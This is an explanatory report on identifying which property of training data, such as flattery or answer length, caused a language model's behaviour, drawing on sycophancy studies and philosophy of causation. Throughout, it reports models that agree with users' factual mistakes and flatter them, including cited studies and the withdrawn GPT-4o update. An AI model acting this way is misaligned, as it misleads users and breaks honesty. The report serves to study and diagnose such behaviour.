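# How to tell whether a property of training caused a model's behaviour or only accompanied it

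## The question, and how training shapes a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its training, and people who find a behaviour they dislike usually want to know which property of the training caused it. These properties usually occur together. For example, a set of example answers may be polite, wordy and often about cooking. One of these properties may have caused the behaviour of a model trained on those answers, while the others only accompanied it.

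In an invented case, a developer has a chat model that corrects users when they get something wrong, and trains it further on a set of example answers. The answers are all factually correct. They are also long, with several paragraphs where one would do, and flattering, with praise for the question at the start and for the person who asked it at the end. After this training, the model agrees when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it agrees with many other mistakes too.

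The flattery may have caused the change, with a habit of praising people growing into a habit of agreeing with them. The length may have caused it, because an answer that must fill six paragraphs tends to build on whatever the user has just said. Or any further training might have weakened the old habit of correcting people, in which case a set of short, dry answers would have done the same damage. These causes could also combine. For example, flattery might have this effect only in long answers. Flattery and length are both training properties, meaning features of the data, the reward or the training procedure that a developer could change while keeping other features as they were. Here they are also bundled properties, meaning that they occur together in the same examples, so nobody can tell their effects apart without further work.

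Flattery and agreement are different behaviours, but people call both "sycophancy", which can make flattery in the training data look like the obvious cause of agreement in the model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish excessive praise from switching to a wrong answer under a user's pressure, and cite earlier work that found models represent the two independently. The claim that praise in the data caused the model's agreement therefore needs evidence, just as the claim that length caused it does.

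*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a real case close to the invented one. The researchers rewrote 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content unchanged, and trained five models on them. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals. As in the invented case, shorter answers or fine-tuning itself might have explained the errors. The warm models' answers were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimated rise in errors on ordinary questions from 7.43 points to 6.99. Training three of the models on a cold rewrite of the same conversations produced no comparable rise in errors, so fine-tuning alone is an unlikely explanation, though the researchers concede that their warm and cold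 answers may differ in more than warmth.

Commercial developers often have less evidence about which change caused a behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including to how it used user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave only an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

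Length and flattery are also correlated outside invented examples, though not always in the same direction. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a weak positive correlation (0.18) between the length of an answer and its sycophancy score, rising above 0.5 for some kinds of prompt. The study could not determine whether its automated judges favoured length or whether praise takes more words. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship when people described a dispute in which they had been at fault. Answers that took their side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

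If a developer removes a property that only accompanied the behaviour, the behaviour stays, but the developer may believe the problem is solved. For example, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the rate of sycophantic flips did not change significantly. The model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%.

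### The stages of training

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The weights start random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and everything the model can do comes from adjusting them.

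Most of the adjusting happens during pretraining, when the model practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such process in full, carried out at the Allen Institute for AI. It describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a stage for handling long documents. The later training that turns the base model into an assistant is called post-training.

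Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers to requests. For simplicity, the invented case uses only supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on long, flattering answers and becomes more likely to write answers like them.

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, a second network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In both methods,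 the language model learns from the differences between the two answers, so comparing two equally long answers provides little information about length, even if both are long.

Preference data give only modest support to the popular explanation that models become agreeable at this stage because people pick answers that tell them they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. These results hardly show that raters choose flattery in general, though a small preference for agreement could still matter after a great deal of training.

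In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The rule can be, for example, the reward model just described or a program that checks whether mathematics or code is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that this method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. A reward that favours agreement can therefore make agreement common only if the model already agrees sometimes. This is one reason why a behaviour may result from several stages of training.

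### Loss, gradient and checkpoints

All of these stages change the weights in much the same way. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of training examples. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, it is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and one that it gave 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, recording how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step the other way:

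new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

It then takes the next batch and repeats, often many thousands of times.

When two properties occur together in the training data, the loss doesn't separate them. The loss on a long, flattering answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and no term in that sum measures flattery or length. Any change to the weights that makes the whole answer more probable will lower the loss, and some of these changes may also make the model more likely to agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A person could read every example and follow every step of the calculation without learning which property caused the model to agree.

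Checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, let researchers see when a behaviour appeared. Blank and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected, and found 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the later reinforcement learning. The increase therefore came during the DPO stage, which narrows the possible causes considerably. But that stage introduced new requests, new answers and a new loss together, so researchers can't tell from the timing alone which of them mattered.

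Checkpoints also let researchers rerun part of training from the same starting point. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes restarting a small OLMo 2 model from a released checkpoint at step 1,907,359 and training it on the developer's own data in the original order, except for substitutions at chosen positions.

Training involves chance, so the same recipe gives a somewhat different model each time the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it typically fixes a new model's initial weights and the order in which the data arrive. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, changing only the seed between runs of the same size. Overall accuracy was mostly consistent, though two runs at the largest size went visibly wrong. But models with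 different seeds often gave different answers to the multiple-choice questions. Their agreement was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the figure may not carry over to bigger ones. Still, a developer who trains one model on flattering answers and another on neutral answers, and finds that they differ, has to ask whether two models trained on the same answers with different seeds would have differed as much.

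### Activations and directions

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes on the way from the input text to the next token. At a given layer and token, they form a list of often thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A direction in this space sometimes corresponds to something recognisable, such as agreement with the user. To look for that direction, a researcher can write pairs of conversations in which the user suggests an answer, and the reply accepts it in one version and gives a different answer in the other. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses pairs of this kind to find such a direction in reward models. Researchers often average the activations over each set and subtract the disagreement average from the agreement average,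 which gives a direction from disagreement towards agreement. They can then measure how far along it the activations lie for any new request, or add some of it to the activations and watch what the model does, which is called steering.

Training examples affect a model's behaviour by changing its weights. The weights and the user's message together produce the activations, which produce the answer.

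### Three questions about one answer

"Why did the model agree that Sydney is the capital?" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and the model agrees. If the model says Canberra when that phrase is removed, the phrase triggered the answer. To find what inside the model computed the answer, a researcher would look for the layers or directions whose activity turned the stated opinion into agreement. They could also ask what in training made the model agree with confident users when the earlier model corrected them.

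Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that separate research communities study these questions, although their methods are similar. They change a piece of the input, a component of the network or a training example, or estimate the effect of changing it, and look at how the output changes. Even finding an influential training example does not identify the training property responsible. If a method picks out one long, flattering answer as the most influential example in the invented dataset, the developer still does not know whether its length or its flattery made it influential.

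This report is about what in training caused a model's behaviour. A separate question is what triggers that behaviour in the finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the question about training is the more scientific one, because an account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, while an account of one finished model covers one set of weights. The two questions have different answers. For example, the phrase "I'm fairly sure" may trigger agreement both in a model that learned the habit from flattery and in one that learned it from something else, so identifying the trigger does not establish what in training caused the habit.

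Looking inside the model can still provide evidence about its training. If flattering examples work by strengthening some internal state, that state should change during training, and suppressing it should reduce the agreement. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises experiments of roughly this kind, in which directions for traits such as sycophancy predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning and could be used to control them. However, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a sycophancy direction from a checkpoint only 12.6 billion tokens into pretraining made another model more sycophantic when researchers added it to that model's activations. Because the direction can exist so early, finding it does not by itself show that fine-tuning caused the behaviour. The developer in the invented case would have to show that fine-tuning made the model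 rely on the direction more, and that the flattery in the examples, not their length, was responsible.

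## What it means for one property to do the causing

In the invented case, the extra training clearly made the model agree with mistakes, and the developer wants to know which property of that training was responsible. Philosophers have argued over questions of this form for decades, mostly while asking whether a person's thoughts cause their actions. Their examples involve singers, pigeons and thermostats, but their definitions also apply to training.

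### Events and their properties

Much of the debate goes back to Donald Davidson, who in the 1960s and 1970s treated causes and effects as events. An event is a particular happening, such as the striking of one match or a single fine-tuning run. Every event has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to a given effect. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The glass shatters because of the sound's acoustic properties, such as its pitch and loudness, and it would have shattered even if her words had meant nothing.

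Different properties of a cause can explain different features of its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of a square paperweight that falls into soft clay. Its shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, while its colour explains neither. Similarly, the length of the training answers may explain why the model now writes long answers, and the flattery may explain why it praises people, but neither explains why it agrees with mistakes.

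Davidson thought it was a mistake to ask which property did the causing. In his view, an event has the same effects however we describe it, and "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing it. On this view, asking which of them produced the effect is like asking whether the event had its effect because somebody described it in English or in German. The comparison works badly for training data, because taking the praise out of the answers may change the trained model, while describing the dataset in German does not.

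Other philosophers treat the property as part of the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists several alternatives to events as causes, including facts and the values of variables. On these views, the cause could be the fact that the answers were flattering, and experiments on training usually treat causes this way. But one still has to decide whether the agreement was caused by that fact or by the fact that the answers were long. Loewer (1998), in *Mental causation*, reported no consensus on what makes a property causally relevant, and each of the main accounts has a well-known weakness.

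### The counterfactual test

David Lewis based his account of causation on counterfactuals. In its simplest form, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In 1987 Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer adapted this idea to properties. On their account, the first event's having property F brings about the second event's having property G when four conditions hold:

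1. The first event caused the second.
2. The first event had F and the second had G.
3. If the first event had not had F, the second would not have had G.
4. Having F and having G are logically and metaphysically independent, so neither guarantees the other by definition or by necessity.

The meaning of the soprano's words fails the third condition, because a meaningless note would also have broken the glass. In the invented case, the first event is the fine-tuning run and F is its use of flattering answers. The second event is the model's reply about Australia, and G is its agreement that Sydney is the capital. Flattery meets the third condition if the model would have said Canberra had it been trained on answers without flattery.

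But the third condition can hold even when F isn't responsible. If the developer deletes the praise at the start and end of every answer, the answers also get shorter. If their length caused the agreement, the agreement would disappear along with the praise, and flattery would pass the test despite having had no effect. Critics therefore proposed a stricter test that removes F while holding the cause's other properties fixed, or at least those that might be responsible instead.

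LePore and Loewer thought this test was too strict for their own subject. Suppose Gus decides to turn on a light and flips the switch. If his brain state had been the same without amounting to a decision, he would still have flipped the switch, so the decision fails the test. But he would also have flipped it if he had made the same decision with a slightly different brain state, so the exact brain state fails too. Louise Antony replied that Davidson can't argue this way, because on his theory mental properties put no constraints on what causes what, so nobody can say what the decision would have caused with a different brain state.

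Length and flattery are easier to separate than a decision and a brain state, because an answer can be long without being flattering. The developer can therefore remove the praise and hold length fixed. But nobody can remove the praise while keeping every word, because the praise consists of some of those words. So the stricter test is reasonable if it holds fixed other possible causes, such as length, but not the parts that make up the property being tested.

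The simplest counterfactual analysis also breaks down when two potential causes are present and either would have been enough, as Lewis conceded in *Causation As Influence*. If both operate, this is called overdetermination. Suppose a lit match starts a fire in a house at the same moment as lightning strikes it. The house would have burned without the match and also without the lightning, so the fire depends on neither. Likewise, flattery might be enough to make the model agree whatever the length, and length might be enough whatever the tone. A developer who removed the flattery but kept the length, then did the reverse, would see no change either time and might conclude that neither mattered.

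In pre-emption, one cause produces an effect that a back-up cause would otherwise have produced. For example, two children throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, and the second flies through the space where the bottle was. The first throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. In *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, Stephen Yablo discusses cases in which the back-up takes over wherever the first chain of events is interrupted, so looking for a point at which the effect depended on that chain does not help identify the cause.

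This could happen in training too. Suppose the developer trains on 1,000 short, flattering answers and then on 1,000 long, plain ones, and either set alone would have made the model agree with mistakes. The flattering answers come first and produce the habit, so the long answers change little. Without the flattering answers, the finished model would behave the same way. Testing a checkpoint from halfway through training would show that the habit was already there, which comparing finished models would not.

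Cases like these led Hall, in *2 concepts of causation*, to argue that there are two causal relations: counterfactual dependence, and production, in which one event brings about another through a connected process. The early flattering answers produced the agreement even though the agreement did not depend on them. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further and denies that there is any single causal relation for a theory to capture. A developer deciding whether to remove flattery from the next dataset mainly needs to know whether the agreement depends on it, while one investigating what went wrong in a particular run may care more about what produced the agreement.

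### Interventions

James Woodward's interventionism, set out in 2003, treats a cause as something one could change in order to change the effect. Unlike a plain counterfactual test, it specifies how the change comes about. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but holding it in place would not stop the storm. It still sounds true that without the fall there would have been no storm, because one imagines better weather. An intervention excludes that case because it has to change the needle without changing the air pressure.

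Claims about training have the same ambiguity. "If the answers had not been flattering, the model would not agree with mistakes" may sound true because the reader imagines that more careful writers wrote the answers. Those writers would also have written shorter answers and perhaps corrected more errors. Woodward's test is to consider what would happen if somebody changed the flattery and left the other causes of agreement alone.

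The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes structural equations as the most popular way of relating causes to counterfactuals. These equations state how each variable responds to changes in others. Let F be 1 if the training answers are flattering and 0 if they are not, let L be 1 if they are long and 0 if they are short, and let A be 1 if the trained model agrees with mistakes. If either property is enough by itself, then

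A = max(F, L)

In the original data, F and L are both 1, so A is 1. Setting F to 0 leaves A at 1, so the simple counterfactual test fails. But if L is 0, changing F from 1 to 0 changes A from 1 to 0. Interventionists count F as a cause of A if changing F changes A for at least one setting of the other variables, so flattery (F) counts as a cause, and length (L) does too for the same reason. Distinguishing overdetermination from pre-emption would require adding more variables to the equations, such as the model's behaviour halfway through training.

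One objection is that this definition is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause and the definition also mentions the outcome's other causes. It therefore can't explain causation to someone who lacks the idea. This matters less to a developer, who already knows that editing a file causes it to change and wants to know what else changes as a result.

A more practical difficulty is that some properties can't change separately. *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* examines a machine that Elliott Sober invented, in which a piece of wire passes through two detectors. The first lets through closed figures with straight sides, and the second lets through anything with three angles. A triangle passes both. It seems to pass the second because it has three angles and not because it has three sides, but nobody can bend a closed, straight-sided wire so that it has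 one without the other. One could instead test the second detector with an open figure that has four sides and three angles, which it would let through, or open the detector to see what it measures. Similarly, if two training properties are inseparable in the examples, researchers can test the model on other inputs or look at its internal states.

### How general the property should be

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. She may have pecked because it was red or because it was scarlet. If the only other target in the room was green, both claims pass the counterfactual test, since a target that was not scarlet would not have been red either. Yablo thinks redness is the better candidate for the cause, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target.

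Yablo calls this requirement proportionality, meaning that a cause should include everything its effect needed and nothing more. *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* defines it using screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Redness screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target of another shade, so scarlet is too narrow to be the cause. Being coloured is too broad, because it does not screen off redness: she would have ignored a blue target.

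Suppose most of the flattering answers begin with "Great question!" The cause might be that phrase, praise in general or a friendly tone. If other compliments have the same effect, the phrase is too narrow a description, and deleting only the phrase won't fix the problem. If friendly answers without praise have no effect, "friendly tone" is too broad, and a developer who removes all friendliness will make the model needlessly colder.

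Proportionality also helps with chains of causes. In an example that Yablo adapts from Laurie Paul, Suzy breaks her wrist while skiing and can type but not write by hand. She types a philosophy paper, and a journal publishes it. The fall caused her to type the paper, and the typed paper led to the publication, but the fall hardly seems to have caused the publication. Proportionality explains why, because the publication required only that she write the paper, whether or not she typed it. Similarly, flattering data might cause a model to open with a compliment, and answers that open with a compliment might go on to agree with mistakes. The flattery in the data would still not have caused the agreement if the model would have agreed without the compliment.

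However, proportionality seems too strong as a condition on true causal claims. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober consider a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though an X of 22 would have had the same effect. It is also hard to know where to stop generalising. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a version of the pecking example in which Sophie would also peck if somebody gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. "The target was red, or she received food, or somebody tickled her chin" then screens off "the target was red", but it is a worse explanation. One response is to prefer natural properties, which group things that are really alike, and to trade naturalness off against generality.

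Woodward offers a more moderate version in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021). In his view, a causal claim is false if it asserts a dependence that does not exist, as when somebody says that Sophie pecks because the target is coloured. A claim can also leave out a dependence that does exist, as "scarlet" leaves out her response to other reds, and the more it leaves out, the less informative it is. By this standard, a claim blaming "Great question!" may be true but incomplete, while one blaming the friendly tone is false if the tone has no effect without praise.

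Woodward's version also fits Ibrahim and colleagues' study of warm answers. If the warm rewriting caused the extra errors, "warmth" may describe the cause correctly but more broadly than necessary, since reassurance or endearments might account for all of the effect.

Yablo argues that almost nothing would count as a cause if a cause had to beat every rival, a requirement he calls superproportionality. Under it, flattery would count only if it would be enough without length and length would not be enough without flattery. If each comparison were as likely to go one way as the other, there would be a 56% chance that neither of two candidates qualified, and a 98% chance that none of five did. Suppose that long, flattering answers make a model agree but that neither property does so alone. Each property fails the requirement because it isn't enough without the other. The agreement would then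 have no cause, even though removing either property would prevent it.

### The exclusion argument

A sceptic might object that flattery can't have caused anything, because the gradient updates did all the causing. Jaegwon Kim made a similar argument about the mind. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes his view that an event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation". If the state of your brain is enough to raise your arm, your wish to raise it seems to play no part in causing the movement.

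The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* divides the problem into four principles, and each has a counterpart in training:

- The flattery in the data caused the model to agree with mistakes.
- The starting weights, the exact tokens, their order and the arithmetic of training were together enough to produce the final weights.
- Flattery is not identical to any particular list of tokens, because countless other wordings would also flatter.
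- If something is enough to cause an outcome, nothing distinct from it is also a cause, except in cases of overdetermination.

These claims can't all be true unless flattery and the tokens overdetermine the result, as the match and the lightning do. The sceptic gives up the first claim. Most philosophers would sooner question the fourth, partly because the sceptic's argument would also show that earthquakes never destroy buildings, since the movements of particles are enough to explain the damage.

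Yablo grants that the fourth principle is sometimes right. His example is a boy in Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine* who points at the town at dawn and believes he is making the clocks ring and the sun rise. The cogwheels were enough to make the courthouse clock ring, so the boy's pointing did nothing. But a property that is part of a sufficient cause can still matter. If Sophie had learned to peck at red, round patches, nobody would call redness irrelevant just because being red and round was enough. Flattery is part of the exact wording of the answers in roughly the way redness is part of being red and round, not a separate event like the boy's pointing.

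Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answer Kim's argument by distinguishing causal efficacy from causal relevance. In one of their examples, a closed flask of boiling water cracks when a particular molecule strikes the glass and breaks the first bond. On their account, that molecule's motion was causally efficacious. The water's temperature was not, but it was causally relevant because it ensured that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. They call an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that some electrical process will produce the right result without being one of those processes. In the same way, flattery may have ensured that some of the training updates would make the model more agreeable, whatever compliments the writers chose.

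Critics reply that this concedes too much, because if the molecule does all the causing, a property that is merely causally relevant can seem to have no effect. Interventionists can avoid the concession. *Exclusion Excluded* argues that the best version of interventionism makes the exclusion principle false, though that version has drawbacks. Peter Menzies instead argues in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* that Yablo's analogy is weaker than it looks and that causal claims should include a contrast. For example, the developer could claim that flattering answers, rather than plain ones, caused the model to agree with the user rather than correct them. The gradient updates don't compete with that claim, because they occur in both kinds of training.

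The developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. If flattery has the role Jackson and Pettit describe, the model should still become agreeable when somebody rewrites every compliment in different words and trains again with a new seed. If it doesn't, the effect depended on the original wording rather than on flattery in general. None of these replies to Kim helps to decide between flattery and length, which are competing explanations because length is neither an ingredient of flattery nor a more detailed description of it.

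### "Because of" and "in virtue of"

Philosophers use "in virtue of" in two ways. In the debate about mental causation, it picks out the property that mattered to the effect, as when the soprano's note broke the glass in virtue of its pitch. It can also describe a relation that is not causal. A target is red in virtue of being scarlet, but being scarlet does not cause it to be red, and we can know the connection without an experiment. Kit Fine, Gideon Rosen and others call this relation grounding and study it separately from causation.

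*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that grounding, much like proportional causation, excludes irrelevant detail. Citing Fine, it notes that a thing's being a scarlet square doesn't ground its being red, because its shape is irrelevant to its colour. This similarity makes grounding and causation easy to confuse, and English uses "because" for both.

A claim about training can seem proved when it is only true by definition. Suppose a developer calls a training example sycophantic if training on it makes a model agree with mistakes. After training on many such examples, the model agrees with mistakes, and the developer reports that sycophantic data caused it. But the developer defined sycophantic examples by this effect, so the claim means only that examples which make models agree with mistakes made this model agree with mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar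 sentence of Davidson's, "the cause of the fire caused the fire", which is true but doesn't identify the cause. The sentence becomes informative if the cause is described independently of the fire, for example as the lighting of a match. The developer likewise needs a description that a person could check by reading the answers before any training, such as "praises the user at least once".

The two meanings of "sycophancy" can make the same mistake hard to notice. If an automated judge's sycophancy score counts praise as well as agreement, a model that merely copies the compliments in its training data will score higher because it praises people. LePore and Loewer's fourth condition rules out effects that follow from the cause by definition, and a developer can apply it here by measuring agreement separately.

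### Triggering and structuring causes

Two people can explain a machine's behaviour differently and both be right. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer cursor. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. The triggering cause explains why the cursor moved at that moment, while the structuring causes explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, turning off the screen.

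Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. The structuring cause is what somebody did earlier to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than the washing machine. Ludwig adds that a cause is structuring only relative to an effect, since the same work was also the triggering cause of the thermostat being connected.

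When a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", the message triggers the model's agreement. A property of training may be a structuring cause, which explains why such a message leads the model to agree rather than correct the user. A training batch that helped structure the model's response in this way was also a triggering cause of the weight change that immediately followed it.

Dretske drew the distinction to show how a belief's content can explain what a person does. A brain state might indicate that food is near, and during learning it might gain control over a movement because it indicates this. The belief's content would then be a structuring cause of the movement. Critics have raised several objections, some of which also affect claims about training.

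Ludwig's most intuitive objection is that people who ask for somebody's reasons are not asking about that person's distant past. A person who came into existence five minutes ago would have no history of learning, but one could still explain what they did by citing their beliefs. The objection is a serious problem for a theory of reasons, but not for the use of structuring causes here, because the developer is asking about the model's history.

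*Dretske and the causality of reasons* makes a related objection to Dretske's comparison of a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room is cold with a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. It argues that the English word "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason. In Dutch, *doordat* can introduce a cause but not a reason, and *aangezien* can introduce a reason but not a cause. A claim about training uses "because" only in the causal sense, whether or not a language model ever has reasons.

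Ludwig also objects that beliefs have no fixed effect on behaviour. Believing that somebody has insulted you may lead you to shout, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. A history that explains why the belief once caused shouting can't explain why it later causes silence. Similarly, the change that flattering training data makes in a model may produce agreement in response to one prompt and only a compliment in response to another. So a property of training usually explains a tendency under certain conditions, and the claim should include those conditions.

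His deepest objection is that, on Dretske's account, a brain state acquires its content by gaining control over behaviour, so the content arrives too late to explain how the state gained control. What the state indicated beforehand must explain that control. *The structuring causes of behavior* (Hofmann and Schulte, 2014) likewise concludes that the real structuring causes differ from the facts about meaning that Dretske had in mind. A developer could make the same mistake by explaining training in terms of its result. Suppose training strengthens an internal state that afterwards serves to please the user. The purpose it serves now can't explain why training strengthened it. The explanation has to cite something that was already true of the data, the reward or the model at the time.

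The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the further problem that learning in the brain seems to respond only to what is physically present there, not to facts about the outside world. Dretske compares this to a vending machine, which accepts a coin because of its size and weight and would accept a good enough counterfeit. Similarly, the answers in the invented case are factually correct, but the training loss depends only on their tokens. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, some of the answers might become false, but training on them would still produce the same weights.

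Correctness can still matter in the counterfactual sense, because writers who wanted incorrect answers would have chosen different words. But it can have an effect only through features of the text that tend to accompany it, such as consistency with what the model learned in pretraining. Flattery raises a milder version of the same issue, since whether a writer sincerely admired the question affects training only if it changes what they wrote.

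### Testing the long, flattering answers

Based on these accounts, the developer could check whether the behaviour would change if only the property in question changed, and whether that property is described at the right level of generality.

In the first test, the developer would write four sets of answers to the same requests, one for each combination of length and tone, and train a separate copy of the original model on each set. The invented figures below show the percentage of users' mistakes that each trained model would accept, and each column assumes a different explanation.

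| Training answers | Flattery alone is enough | Length alone is enough | Either is enough | Both are needed | Any fine-tuning is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and flattering | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Short and flattering | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Long and plain | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Short and plain | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The original training gives only the top row, which is the same under every explanation. Suppose the developer then removes the flattery but keeps the answers long. If the rate falls to 10%, the agreement depended on flattery, but flattery may have this effect only in long answers. If the rate stays at 40%, flattery may still be enough by itself, with length as a second sufficient cause. To distinguish these possibilities, the developer also has to train on short answers. Real figures would also vary with the random seed,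 and the developer would have to replace the praise with something else to keep the plain answers long.

If the results match the first column, the developer can vary the flattery itself by training separately on answers that praise only the question, answers that praise only the person, and answers that are warm but contain no praise. "Flattery" was too broad a description if only praise for the person raises the rate, and too narrow if warm answers without praise raise it just as much. The description of the behaviour needs testing in the same way, because the model may have learned to give in only when users sound confident, not to agree with mistakes in general.

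After both tests, the developer might be able to claim that, on requests like these, training on answers that praised the person, rather than on plain answers of the same length, made the model accept confident users' mistakes more often.

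## Stating the claim and weighing what was merely observed

"Flattering data makes models sycophantic" sounds like a causal claim, but nobody could test it as it stands. It leaves open what the answers would have contained instead of flattery, what counts as sycophancy and which models the claim covers. A testable version has four parts, which the developer in the invented case might fill in like this:

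- Property: the answers contain at least one sentence praising the person who asked.
- Contrast: plain answers of the same length to the same requests.
- Behaviour and measure: the model accepts a user's confident mistake, counted over 500 test questions by a judge that ignores praise.
- Scope: supervised fine-tuning of this chat model on about 1,000 answers.

Changing any one of these can change the conclusion. For example, if the fine-tuned model is compared with the model before any further training, the difference also includes any effect of fine-tuning itself. Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for this by also fine-tuning cold models.

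The claim can be true even if praise is only one of several causes. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines the causal effect of a data property as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. If replacing the praise lowers the rate of accepted mistakes from 40% to 30%, praise had an effect of 10 percentage points, even though most of the behaviour remains.

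*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could calculate it exactly. Here the estimand is the difference between two acceptance rates. A developer who writes this down before seeing any results can't quietly switch to whichever measure happened to change.

### One finished model or training runs in general

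A causal claim can be about a kind of training run or about one finished model, and one claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose a developer trains ten models on flattering answers and ten on plain ones, each with a different random seed. Six of the models trained on flattering answers accept 40% of mistakes. The other four accept 10%, as do all ten trained on plain answers. Flattering answers then raise the rate by 18 percentage points on average, which is useful to know when choosing the next dataset. But if the developer released one of the four models that stayed at 10%, training on flattering answers did not raise that model's rate.

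Biderman and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Some methods estimate an example's average effect if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained. Others estimate its effect in the actual training run. The answers differ because data seen late in training has more influence on the model. A batch of flattering examples that happened to come last might affect the released model strongly but have much less effect on average over all possible orders. Biderman and colleagues complain that papers commonly confuse the two questions.

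A general claim needs several runs in each condition, with different seeds and preferably different data orders. Averaging over them treats the peculiarities of each run as noise. Those peculiarities may be part of the explanation for one released model's behaviour, so even a hundred runs with other seeds may not settle what happened in that model. Somebody investigating it needs evidence from its own history: its checkpoints, the order of its data and, if possible, a rerun with the same seed in which only the property changes. One such rerun is only weak evidence about other seeds.

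### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest concerns association, or whether two things occur together. The middle concerns intervention, or whether changing one changes the other. The highest concerns counterfactuals, or whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to research on the insides of language models, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their main example.

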